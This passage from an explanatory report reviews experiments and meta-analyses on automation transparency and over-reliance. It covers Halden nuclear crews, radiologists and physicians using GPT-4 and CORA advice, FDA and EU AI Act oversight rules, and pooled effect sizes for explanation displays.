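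The operators' opinions supported the lumberjack effect. They reported more difficulty carrying out procedures when the automation did more, and the degree of automation accounted for about 20% of the variation in their ratings. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that the operators may have been unused to the software or disliked it. Both readings are reasonable. Laboratory participants have also misjudged how explanations affected them, so when operators feel out of the loop, researchers have reason to look for worse performance but still need to measure it.

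Critics also thought that eight crews were too few to detect an effect on performance, and a simple calculation supports them. With eight crews each trying two versions, there is an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it averages about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences, which is very large. Skraaning and Jamieson had conceded that the original test may have been weak, so they added data from two more scenarios in the same series. They estimated the power of this larger analysis at 94%, and the effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). This is good evidence against a large undetected effect, although a modest one could still exist.

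Endsley also objected that each crew went through four scenarios and had reason to expect a stuck valve after the first. The additional data do not solve this problem. Skraaning and Jamieson respond that they randomised the order and that crews did not simply learn the solution, since some never found it and others were slow to apply it. Randomising prevents one version of the software from always benefiting from practice, but crews could still expect the failure after the first scenario. This matters because the lumberjack effect may depend on surprise, as the fear is that people stop watching automation that seldom fails.

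Finally, the experiment did not measure how well crews performed when nothing was wrong, so it could not show both sides of the trade-off and is only a limited test of the full model. The missing failure effect is just as relevant, though, because designers would still want to know whether more automation makes failures harder to handle.

### How much of the lumberjack effect survives

Endsley argues that a few contrary results cannot refute a tendency, and that accidents show it also occurs among experts. For example, in one list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, Endsley classifies 58% as cases in which crews had lost awareness or were out of the loop. This shows that the problem occurs in real cockpits, but not that it becomes more common with more automation, because the list leaves out uneventful flights and does not compare aircraft with different degrees of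 automation.

Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the model's supporters present it as making a general prediction, so they should either confirm it in realistic settings or say when it applies. This is a fair demand, but there is little evidence from experts on either side. Jamieson and Skraaning reviewed four experiments from the meta-analysis that used professionals or more complex settings. Only two measured performance after a failure, and neither found a significant effect. One of these had just six participants. In the other, 20 air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, though the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14).

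It may also be hard to say what counts as more automation in realistic work. When Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed a 1998 Halden experiment, they tried to rank its six scenarios by level of automation, using how often automatic devices acted, how long they were active and how much operators did by hand. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula. This is less of a problem for the 2020 experiment, because the four versions of the procedure software had a clearer order, but it is a problem for any designer who wants to apply the lumberjack effect to a whole plant.

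There is good support for the prediction that more automation usually improves routine work. The prediction that it also makes breakdowns harder to handle has moderate support from laboratory tasks, mostly with students, but has not been confirmed or refuted for trained crews. The valve experiment is evidence against a large, universal effect. It does not show that operators become more alert as automation does more, because its measure of awareness was too indirect.

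Displays may explain part of the disagreement. Endsley suggests that the procedure software may have been transparent enough to keep crews informed and so prevent the expected harm. If so, the result would support critics of silent automation, since it would show that highly automated systems can be safe when operators can follow what the automation is doing. The experiment cannot test this, because all crews using a given version had the same kind of display. A test would have to compare high and low degrees of automation, each with a sparse and a fuller display.

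### Failures that the automation hides

None of these experiments gave professionals a highly automated system that kept acting on false information without any sign of trouble. The Army software made ordinary mistakes at a fixed rate, and the nuclear procedure software stopped when it could not continue.

The Halden researchers have been preparing experiments on hidden failures. By October 2024, they had set up a compact laboratory with a simulator of a single small modular reactor, where they could test operators one at a time. In their scenarios, automation may keep working toward its set targets without detecting that part of the plant has failed, compensate for the failure in a way that hides it from operators, or work against another automatic system. These scenarios resemble the fuel leak on the Air Transat flight and the false altitude on the Turkish one more closely than a stuck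 valve does.

Testing operators individually makes it easier to collect enough observations, which eight crews could not provide. It also removes the colleague who might notice what the first person missed. The researchers aim to find out whether operators find such failures hard to handle before testing remedies. The most useful next experiment for the argument about silence would show some operators, but not others, the automation's estimate of the plant's state, with the same hidden fault for both groups.

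## Experiments in which AI systems explain their advice

Unlike the designers of the vehicle task, the developers of a machine-learning system often cannot show how it reached a decision. If a user asks why the system gave an answer, the system or a separate method has to produce an explanation afterwards.

### Explanations produced after the fact

One common method, SHAP, changes the details of a case and measures how the output changes. If a system prices a used car above $15,000, SHAP might attribute most of that result to the car's low mileage. Similarly, a saliency map highlights the areas of a picture that most affected the output. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, warn that such explanations only approximate the system's behaviour, so they may be incomplete, imprecise or misleading.

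Large language models can write out reasons for their advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that these reasons may not match how the model reached its answer. An explanation can therefore be wrong about the patient or about the model's reasoning. A doctor can still use a medically sound explanation if the model reached the diagnosis in some other way, but the explanation then gives the doctor little idea of when the model is likely to fail.

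A system can disclose other things besides its reasons. Software that looks for cancer in breast scans might state that it is right on 83% of scans, show that it is 60% confident about the scan on the screen, or highlight the spot that led to its answer. The overall figure helps a hospital decide whether to use the software, but doesn't show a radiologist which scans it got wrong. A confidence rating can show which answers are more likely to be wrong if it is well calibrated, meaning that the software is right on about 60% of the scans for which it reports 60% confidence. Reasons, such as the highlighted spot, may help a radiologist find a particular mistake.

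### Telling people how accurate the system is

Melina Kunar, Giovanni Montana and Derrick Watson tested how knowing an AI system's accuracy affects the people using it in a 2024 experiment, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*. More than 600 people without medical training learned to look for cancer in specially designed breast scans. Most had help from software that marked suspicious areas and was accurate on 33%, 66% or 83% of scans. Only some of these people knew the figure.

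People who knew the figure were worse at telling scans with cancer from scans without it. They missed about as many cancers as the others, but at the two lower accuracy levels they raised more false alarms. They were also more inclined overall to report cancer.

Kunar and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to over-reliance on the software. This is surprising, because learning that software is right only a third of the time ought to make people rely on it less. People who knew the software was poor may instead have searched harder themselves and reported more doubtful spots. If over-reliance were the cause, these false alarms should be concentrated on scans that the software had wrongly marked.

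The accuracy figure was also hard to use because it combined different errors into a single percentage. The software could miss a cancer, mark the wrong place or mark a healthy scan. A radiologist deciding whether to believe a mark needs to know how often marks are right. The experiment is good evidence that an overall accuracy figure can hurt novices, but it did not test professionals or more specific information.

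In the earlier experiments with simpler advisers, confidence ratings for individual cases helped only if low-confidence advice was usually wrong. A language model's wording may also convey confidence, whether or not the model displays a rating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured text makes doctors more likely to accept wrong advice, but found no study that tested this directly.

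### Explanations that highlight parts of an image

Even a bare suggestion can badly mislead experts. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

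In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from biased AI advice. They gave clinicians written patient cases with AI recommendations, some of them systematically biased. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, reports that the biased recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. People often doubt explanations because of this result, but it does not rule out a partial benefit.

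A later experiment with brain scans suggests that any benefit from such images may be small. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

A saliency map shows which part of an image the system relied on, but not how the system interpreted it. A system that mistakes a harmless cyst for a tumour may highlight the same spot as one that identifies the cyst correctly. The map could still expose an error if the system had relied on something irrelevant, such as a label at the edge of the scan.

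### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

A written explanation can show how a system interpreted the evidence. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The second received a diagnosis from OpenAI's GPT-4 with little or no explanation, the third received a ranked list of five possible diagnoses from GPT-4 with short justifications, and the fourth received a single GPT-4 diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

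| | Diagnosis only | Five possible diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed it when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed it when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Gain in accuracy over working without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |

The ranges in the table cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also did significantly better than those who saw only a diagnosis, by 7.2 points.

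Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's errors. That may be true compared with the list of five diagnoses, which radiologists perhaps assumed covered every reasonable possibility. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The two groups differed more in how readily they accepted correct diagnoses, as people in the vehicle experiments did with a fuller display.

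Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right about one more patient in 20 when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues therefore looked separately at patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, and found no significant benefit from the reasoning. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was right, still favoured the reasoning. The first analysis left out the cases in which the format could matter most, so it does not rule out a benefit. But the overall gain probably overstates how much the explanation itself helped.

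The radiologists may not have examined the reasoning closely. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, they followed it 94% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound. They may have recognised the diagnosis without needing the explanation, which would be good medical practice but would also mean that they did not rely on the reasoning to judge the advice.

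### Physicians and cited sources

A language model can also cite sources, which a user can check without knowing how the model works. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, an assistant that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

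Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. No group saw CORA's answers without sources, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the citations.

The sources appeared to influence the physicians most when the physicians disagreed with CORA. The table covers the cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

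| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw support for a wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Supportive sources can be especially misleading in such cases because they are usually a good sign. CORA was right on 93% of the questions for which most raters found a supportive source and on 66% of the others.

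However, Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive sources. They told physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Being persuaded could therefore be a cause of seeing support as well as a result of it. The figure for wrong answers is also based on only 23 decisions.

The physicians rejected right answers from CORA in 61 cases and accepted wrong ones in 17, so over-reliance was the less common mistake. If they had always taken CORA's answer when they disagreed with it, they would have been right in 171 of these 219 cases instead of 141, which would be an improvement if both mistakes were equally harmful. But they would then have caught none of its errors, and in medicine some errors are much worse than others.

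### Whether transparency strengthens reliance more than it corrects beliefs

Matschak and colleagues studied why explanations might encourage over-reliance. Two hundred people recruited online judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing an AI system's estimate. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The system had been right 98% of the time in tests, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct.

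After the task, participants rated the system. Those who found it more transparent also rated it as more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who gave higher ratings for competence and responsibility more often abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. When the analysis controlled for those two ratings, perceived transparency was associated with fewer such mistakes. The researchers found no significant links of this kind for changes from wrong to right answers. They conclude that transparency strengthens reliance more readily than it helps people correct their beliefs.

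The overall results are more balanced than this conclusion suggests. Perceived transparency had almost the same total association with good changes (0.174) as with bad ones (0.173), and both were statistically significant. The difference appears only when the analysis splits each total into separate paths.

Participants' ratings also cannot establish what caused their behaviour, because someone who had followed the system's advice might afterwards rate it as clear and competent to justify doing so. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, and receiving one had a correlation of 0.04 with the number of good changes and 0.11 with the number of bad ones. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.14 in a sample of 200. The experiment suggests a plausible way for explanations to cause over-reliance, but does not show that they did.

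### When people can check an explanation

People defer more to AI advice that is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. An explanation's usefulness may therefore depend on what people can compare it with. In the vehicle task, people could compare the Recommender's symbols with a map. A radiologist can check the scan for the features that GPT-4 mentions. The people pricing cars could see which details had influenced the estimate but had no independent way to tell whether those details should have added $500 or $5,000.

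Physicians could easily check whether CORA's sources supported its answer, but this didn't tell them whether the answer fit the patient. For example, a textbook passage may correctly describe the treatment for rosacea, a common skin condition, and so support an answer that recommends it. If the patient actually has lupus, the answer is still wrong, and the physician has to compare the passage with the patient's symptoms to find the mistake. This may explain why citations that seemed to support CORA's answers protected so little against wrong ones.

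Even people who can check a machine's advice sometimes follow it when it is wrong, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did with the scans in front of them. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish people who never consult readily available evidence against the machine from people who know of such evidence and follow the machine anyway. An explanation that points to the evidence could help the first group, but people in the second group already have it and may need a reason to trust their own judgement.

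These comparisons are only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and error rates. A direct test would give two groups the same advice and explanation but show only one of them the evidence that the explanation refers to. It would also need a third group that saw the evidence and the advice without an explanation, since people may catch errors just by looking at the case.

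### The US rule on independent review

Regulators have to decide what to require before such tests exist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but US law exempts some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in January, explains how developers can meet this condition.

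The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant information and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA also recommends that developers put the most important information first and avoid overload.

Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, so the FDA would still oversee the systems that read scans in these experiments. CORA, which answered written questions, is closer to what the exemption covers. The physicians using it had the cited sources on the screen and had to judge each one, which is more review than most clinicians would do on a busy day. They still abandoned right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Being able to review the basis for advice evidently does not guarantee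 that a clinician's judgement remains independent.

The experiments give more support to the guidance on urgent decisions. The FDA does not consider software for such decisions to meet the condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning and are more prone to over-reliance. Navigators took longer to work out an autonomous ship's plans when they also saw its reasoning, and in the vehicle task a fuller display did not make up for a short deadline. But having enough time does not necessarily prevent over-reliance, since Spitzer's radiologists had no time limit and still followed wrong diagnoses.

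The rule exempts software because a clinician can review it, which makes the clinician a safeguard, much as Boeing made pilots the backup for a single sensor. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that their software meets this condition. These tests would be more informative if developers included wrong recommendations and counted how many the clinicians rejected.

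### The EU rules on transparency and oversight

The EU's AI Act has separate articles on transparency and human control for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 13* requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must state the expected level of accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also describe any technical means the system has of explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not require an explanation of every decision.

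Instructions that meet the accuracy requirement can include much more than a single percentage. If they state that a system often misses small tumours in dense tissue, for example, a radiologist knows when to look more carefully. Kunar and colleagues did not test this kind of information, so their experiment casts less doubt on the requirement than it may seem to.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. In cockpit terms, the article requires directability as well as observability. Every participant in the experiments could reject the AI's advice, but many accepted wrong advice anyway, which shows that the power to reject advice is not sufficient by itself.

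Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI systems, which it calls automation bias. Matschak and colleagues recommend warnings about a system's limits and reminders that the final decision belongs to the user, but they did not test either. Overseers may find it hard to remain aware of the bias, since most participants in the route-choice experiment believed that they had not trusted the AI blindly. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments support this concern, because the format of GPT-4's advice greatly affected how often radiologists followed its mistakes.

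Neither article applies yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover. For those products, the European Commission may limit some requirements where the other laws offer at least equivalent protection.

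For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions, such as certain police and border uses. This safeguard relies less on the quality of the system's explanations, but it works only if the second person does not simply defer to the same output. Experimenters could test for such deference by comparing pairs who both see the system's answer with pairs in which one person judges the case without it.

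## Reviews and meta-analyses

The experiments described so far have had conflicting results on whether operators perform better when they can see more of what automation is doing. Several researchers have tried to combine the results, some by averaging the effects and others by sorting the findings to look for a pattern.

### How a meta-analysis averages results

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as seconds or the percentage of correct choices, so a meta-analysis converts each result into an effect size, d. This is usually the difference between average scores with and without the display, divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

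The analysis then takes a weighted average. A random-effects analysis, which allows the true effect to differ between studies, gives each study the weight

w = 1 / (v + τ²)

Here v is the sampling variance of the study's estimate, which is larger for small studies, and τ² is the variance of the true effects across studies. The pooled effect is the sum of w × d divided by the sum of w.

If results vary a lot between studies, the average may describe none of them. Suppose a display improves performance by 0.5 when operators have a minute to decide and worsens it by 0.5 when they have five seconds. If a meta-analysis includes equal numbers of similar experiments under each time limit, the pooled effect is zero, which is wrong for both.

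A confidence interval shows how precisely the average effect has been estimated, but a designer needs a prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects a new display is likely to have. In an invented example, ten experiments each compare two groups of 20 people, the pooled effect is 0.4, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.77, so the displays help on average. But the 95% prediction interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.4. If the estimates are exactly right, about one such display in six makes performance worse.

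### A large benefit and an inconclusive result

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) drew on 81 studies and found a clear benefit from transparency. Pharmer and colleagues, including Wickens, report that introducing or increasing transparency had a large effect on accuracy and a medium effect on speed. Their analysis covered both normal operation and failures of the automation. Transparency also improved situation awareness and made people depend on the automation more.

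If people only came to depend more on the automation, they would respond worse to its failures. A benefit in both normal operation and failures would therefore be more encouraging than the vehicle experiments, in which fuller displays mainly helped people accept correct advice.

In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi describes a more selective analysis from a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto. It included only randomised controlled trials that told people about the automation in uncertain situations where they had something to lose. Forty-six experiments qualified, 30 of which measured task performance. To avoid averaging unlike changes, Rajabiyazdi separated displays that added one type of information from those that added two or more.

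In one analysis in the thesis *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies of task performance and reports that they do not support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average. Across the thesis, Rajabiyazdi found little evidence that designers can apply transparency as a general principle.

Failing to establish a benefit does not show that there is none. In the invented example above, the confidence interval extended about 0.37 either side of the average, so ten studies like those could easily miss a true average benefit of 0.3. Rajabiyazdi also found that many papers reported their data incompletely or in a form that a meta-analysis could not use. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the studies' quality or the risk that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

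### Why the two analyses differ

The results conflict less than they appear to. Transparency could have a substantial average benefit that ten varied studies were too few to detect. The analyses also differed in what they counted as transparency.

Sargent and colleagues included displays of the raw data behind the automation's advice, ratings of its confidence, and instructions about its algorithm. These may work in different ways. An operator who sees the raw data may do better from knowing more about the task, without understanding the automation any better. Rajabiyazdi required disclosure about the automation itself, which would probably exclude some raw-data displays. A broad definition brings in more studies and makes the average more precise, but makes it harder to tell which displays the average applies to.

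The outcomes differed too. Sargent and colleagues reported accuracy and speed separately, while Rajabiyazdi pooled measures of task performance. If a display makes people slower but more accurate, the pooled result may depend on which measure each experiment contributed.

Sargent and colleagues looked at failures as well as normal operation. Rajabiyazdi divided the ten studies by how many tasks participants had and how skilled they were, which left some groups with only one or two studies, too few to show where transparency helps. The division also does not separate correct automation from faulty automation.

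Researchers could narrow the disagreement by applying Rajabiyazdi's inclusion rules to the 81 studies and checking whether the large effect on accuracy remains. For now, the larger analysis is reasonable evidence that the displays researchers have tested tend to help, but much weaker evidence that a particular new display will help.

### What explanations add to AI advice

*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), a meta-analysis of AI explanations, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It pooled 16 studies from 14 papers in which people chose between two answers, and measured performance as the share of correct decisions. Haag searched three databases in January 2023, then followed citations to and from the relevant papers. The analysis excluded papers without usable standard deviations and experiments in which the same people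 tried several versions, because they might have improved with practice.

| Comparison | Pooled effect | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no advice | 0.48 | 95% interval 0.21 to 0.75 |
| Explained AI advice against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 95% interval −0.01 to 0.18 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.07 | p = 0.47 |
| The same, studies with some concerns | −0.02 | p = 0.89 |
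| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.38 | p < 0.001 |

People who received advice with an explanation clearly did better than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.48 means that the average person with explained advice outperformed about 68% of people working alone. But this comparison measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. The average person who received both outperformed about 54% of those who received only the advice, where 50% would mean no difference.

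Haag writes that the second result lets us reject the hypothesis of no effect, but its p-value of 0.074 is above the usual 5% threshold. Haag then concludes that explanations had no detectable effect beyond that of the advice, which is the better reading. The interval is compatible with a small average benefit, but not a moderate one.

The small benefit depends heavily on studies at high risk of bias, meaning those whose design, conduct or reporting could have distorted the result. Explanations had a substantial effect only in those studies. Schemmer and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis of nine papers also found a small advantage that was not statistically significant. The two analyses shared some studies, so the earlier one does not provide fully independent support.

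Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The pooled effect was 0.06 for explanations that show which inputs mattered, as SHAP does, 0.17 for counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the AI's answer, and 0.18 for explanations that show similar cases. The interval for similar cases ran from −0.43 to 0.80, so the estimates are too imprecise to rank the types or to show that the choice between them doesn't matter.

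Haag pooled overall accuracy, so an effect near zero could also mean that opposite effects on accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice roughly cancelled out. An analyst would have to pool the two effects separately to find out.

The search also predates most research on explanations written by language models, so Haag's average is weak evidence about the value of the kind of reasoning GPT-4 gave Spitzer's radiologists.

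### Safety-critical work

Most of the concern about silent automation involves work in which mistakes can kill people. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir focused on such work in their 2022 review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They searched for peer-reviewed experiments, published from January 2000 to early January 2021, that compared degrees of transparency. Of the 1,714 results, 17 met their criteria, and about half of those had a military setting.

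The reviewers recorded whether each outcome improved, worsened or stayed the same, but did not calculate an average. Nine studies measured situation awareness, and transparency either improved it or made no difference. Workload rose in only two studies. In one, the increase was mainly in ratings of physical demand, perhaps because participants had more text to read.

Transparency often improved performance, but not always. In one study of uncrewed vehicles, operators took longer to respond to proposed plans. In the Halden experiment with automation that ran the whole nuclear plant, crews with separate displays of its activities detected fewer process deviations. The reviewers still considered transparency promising for people who respond to an agent's proposals or supervise its work, and found that it generally helped without adding to workload. They did not extend this conclusion to people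 who only monitor.

Counting results in this way gives a useful overview of the evidence, but it treats a small study that found nothing significant as evidence of no effect. The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other non-experts. Of the four with experienced participants, two used ordinary car drivers. Only two studies clearly tested professionals, one with nuclear operators and one with airline pilots.

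The choice of measure could also change the result. In one study, transparency improved situation awareness on a test of what participants knew, but not on a questionnaire in which they rated their own awareness. The reviewers suggest that the questionnaire may measure confidence more than awareness.

All 17 studies compared less information with more, usually by adding items to those already on the display. This makes it hard to tell which item helped. If operators did best when they saw an agent's status, reasoning and predictions together, they might have done just as well with only the status and predictions.

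### Tests of the SAT model

Eight of the 17 studies based their displays on the three-level SAT model, which experiments have supported only weakly and inconsistently. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the published tests in 2020 and found that more transparency sometimes improved task performance, but the improvement did not reliably continue from one level to the next. Effects on workload were mostly weak and not significant. Effects on trust were clear in some experiments, but in another they appeared only in certain blocks of the data.

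Three of the papers reported no results for situation awareness, although the model is built around it. Another found some of the predicted improvements, which Skraaning and colleagues call small. They give the effect sizes as η² = 0.6–0.7, which is probably a misprint for 0.06–0.07, because η² is the share of variation an effect accounts for and 60% would be very large. A further experiment found no effect on situation awareness.

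Skraaning and colleagues concluded that it was too early to accept the model as validated, partly because researchers had applied it inconsistently. Some displays showed information from one level at another level, or repeated it at both, and displays from the research facility that developed the model were inconsistent with one another. A failed prediction could therefore mean that the model is wrong or that the display did not follow it. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted a baseline condition, because experiments that compare only degrees of disclosure cannot show what the first level contributes.

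Two other reviews from 2020 reached similar conclusions. Bhaskara and colleagues found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, but no consistent gain from adding more of it. In *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson compared several models and found that attempts to validate them were mostly incomplete or inconclusive. Each review covered five experiments, two of which appeared in both. The reviews agree partly because they draw on the same small body of research, so their agreement adds less support than if they had examined separate experiments.

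### Displays that adapt

If the same information helps at some moments and hinders at others, a display that changes with the situation might work better than any fixed one. In *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues (2025) connect transparency with this kind of design. For example, a cockpit display might show the automation's reasoning during cruise and only its next action during an approach.

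The meta-analyses provide little evidence on whether an adaptive display would work. Rajabiyazdi wanted to classify experiments by how flexibly they provided transparency, but the literature did not contain the necessary information. An adaptive display also has to detect when the operator needs more transparency. It could probably detect a busy approach from the phase of flight, but it might not detect that the automation was using a false reading. It might then hide the automation's reasoning just when the operator needed to question it.

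### The failures that experiments leave out

A meta-analysis can only average over the situations that experimenters have created, and that range can be narrow. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 driving studies and matched 93 failure events to Skraaning and Jamieson's classification, with some events fitting more than one category. In 82 events, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Twenty-two involved takeovers that software or hardware faults could have caused, and only two were systemic failures, such as automation acting on faulty sensor data.

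This partly contradicts Skraaning and Jamieson's impression that experimenters nearly always stage a sudden, unexplained loss of automation. Hidden modes were common in the driving studies, but many of the scenarios resembled one another and left out much of what goes wrong on real roads. Kanaan and Donmez suggest this may be because researchers have to guess how new technology will fail, lack the resources to build more realistic failures, or choose a familiar scenario for convenience. Some research questions also do not require a variety of failures.

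The review covered driving research in general, not experiments on transparency, so its proportions may not apply to the other analyses. If they did, only about two of the 81 studies that Sargent and colleagues used would include a systemic failure. Adding more experiments of the usual kind would make the average more precise but no more relevant to such failures. The random-effects method does not solve this, because it estimates variation only among the kinds of study in the sample.

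Including the missing failures could raise or lower the averages. Transparency might help more than the pooled estimates suggest, because an operator whose automation is acting on a false reading may have no other clue to what is wrong. It might also help less, because a display that repeats the false reading can make the automation's behaviour look reasonable. A designer applying the earlier worked example to a failure like the one that activated MCAS would need to know r1 − r0, the amount by which a display improves the chance of recovery, and could not get that figure from any of these pooled effects.
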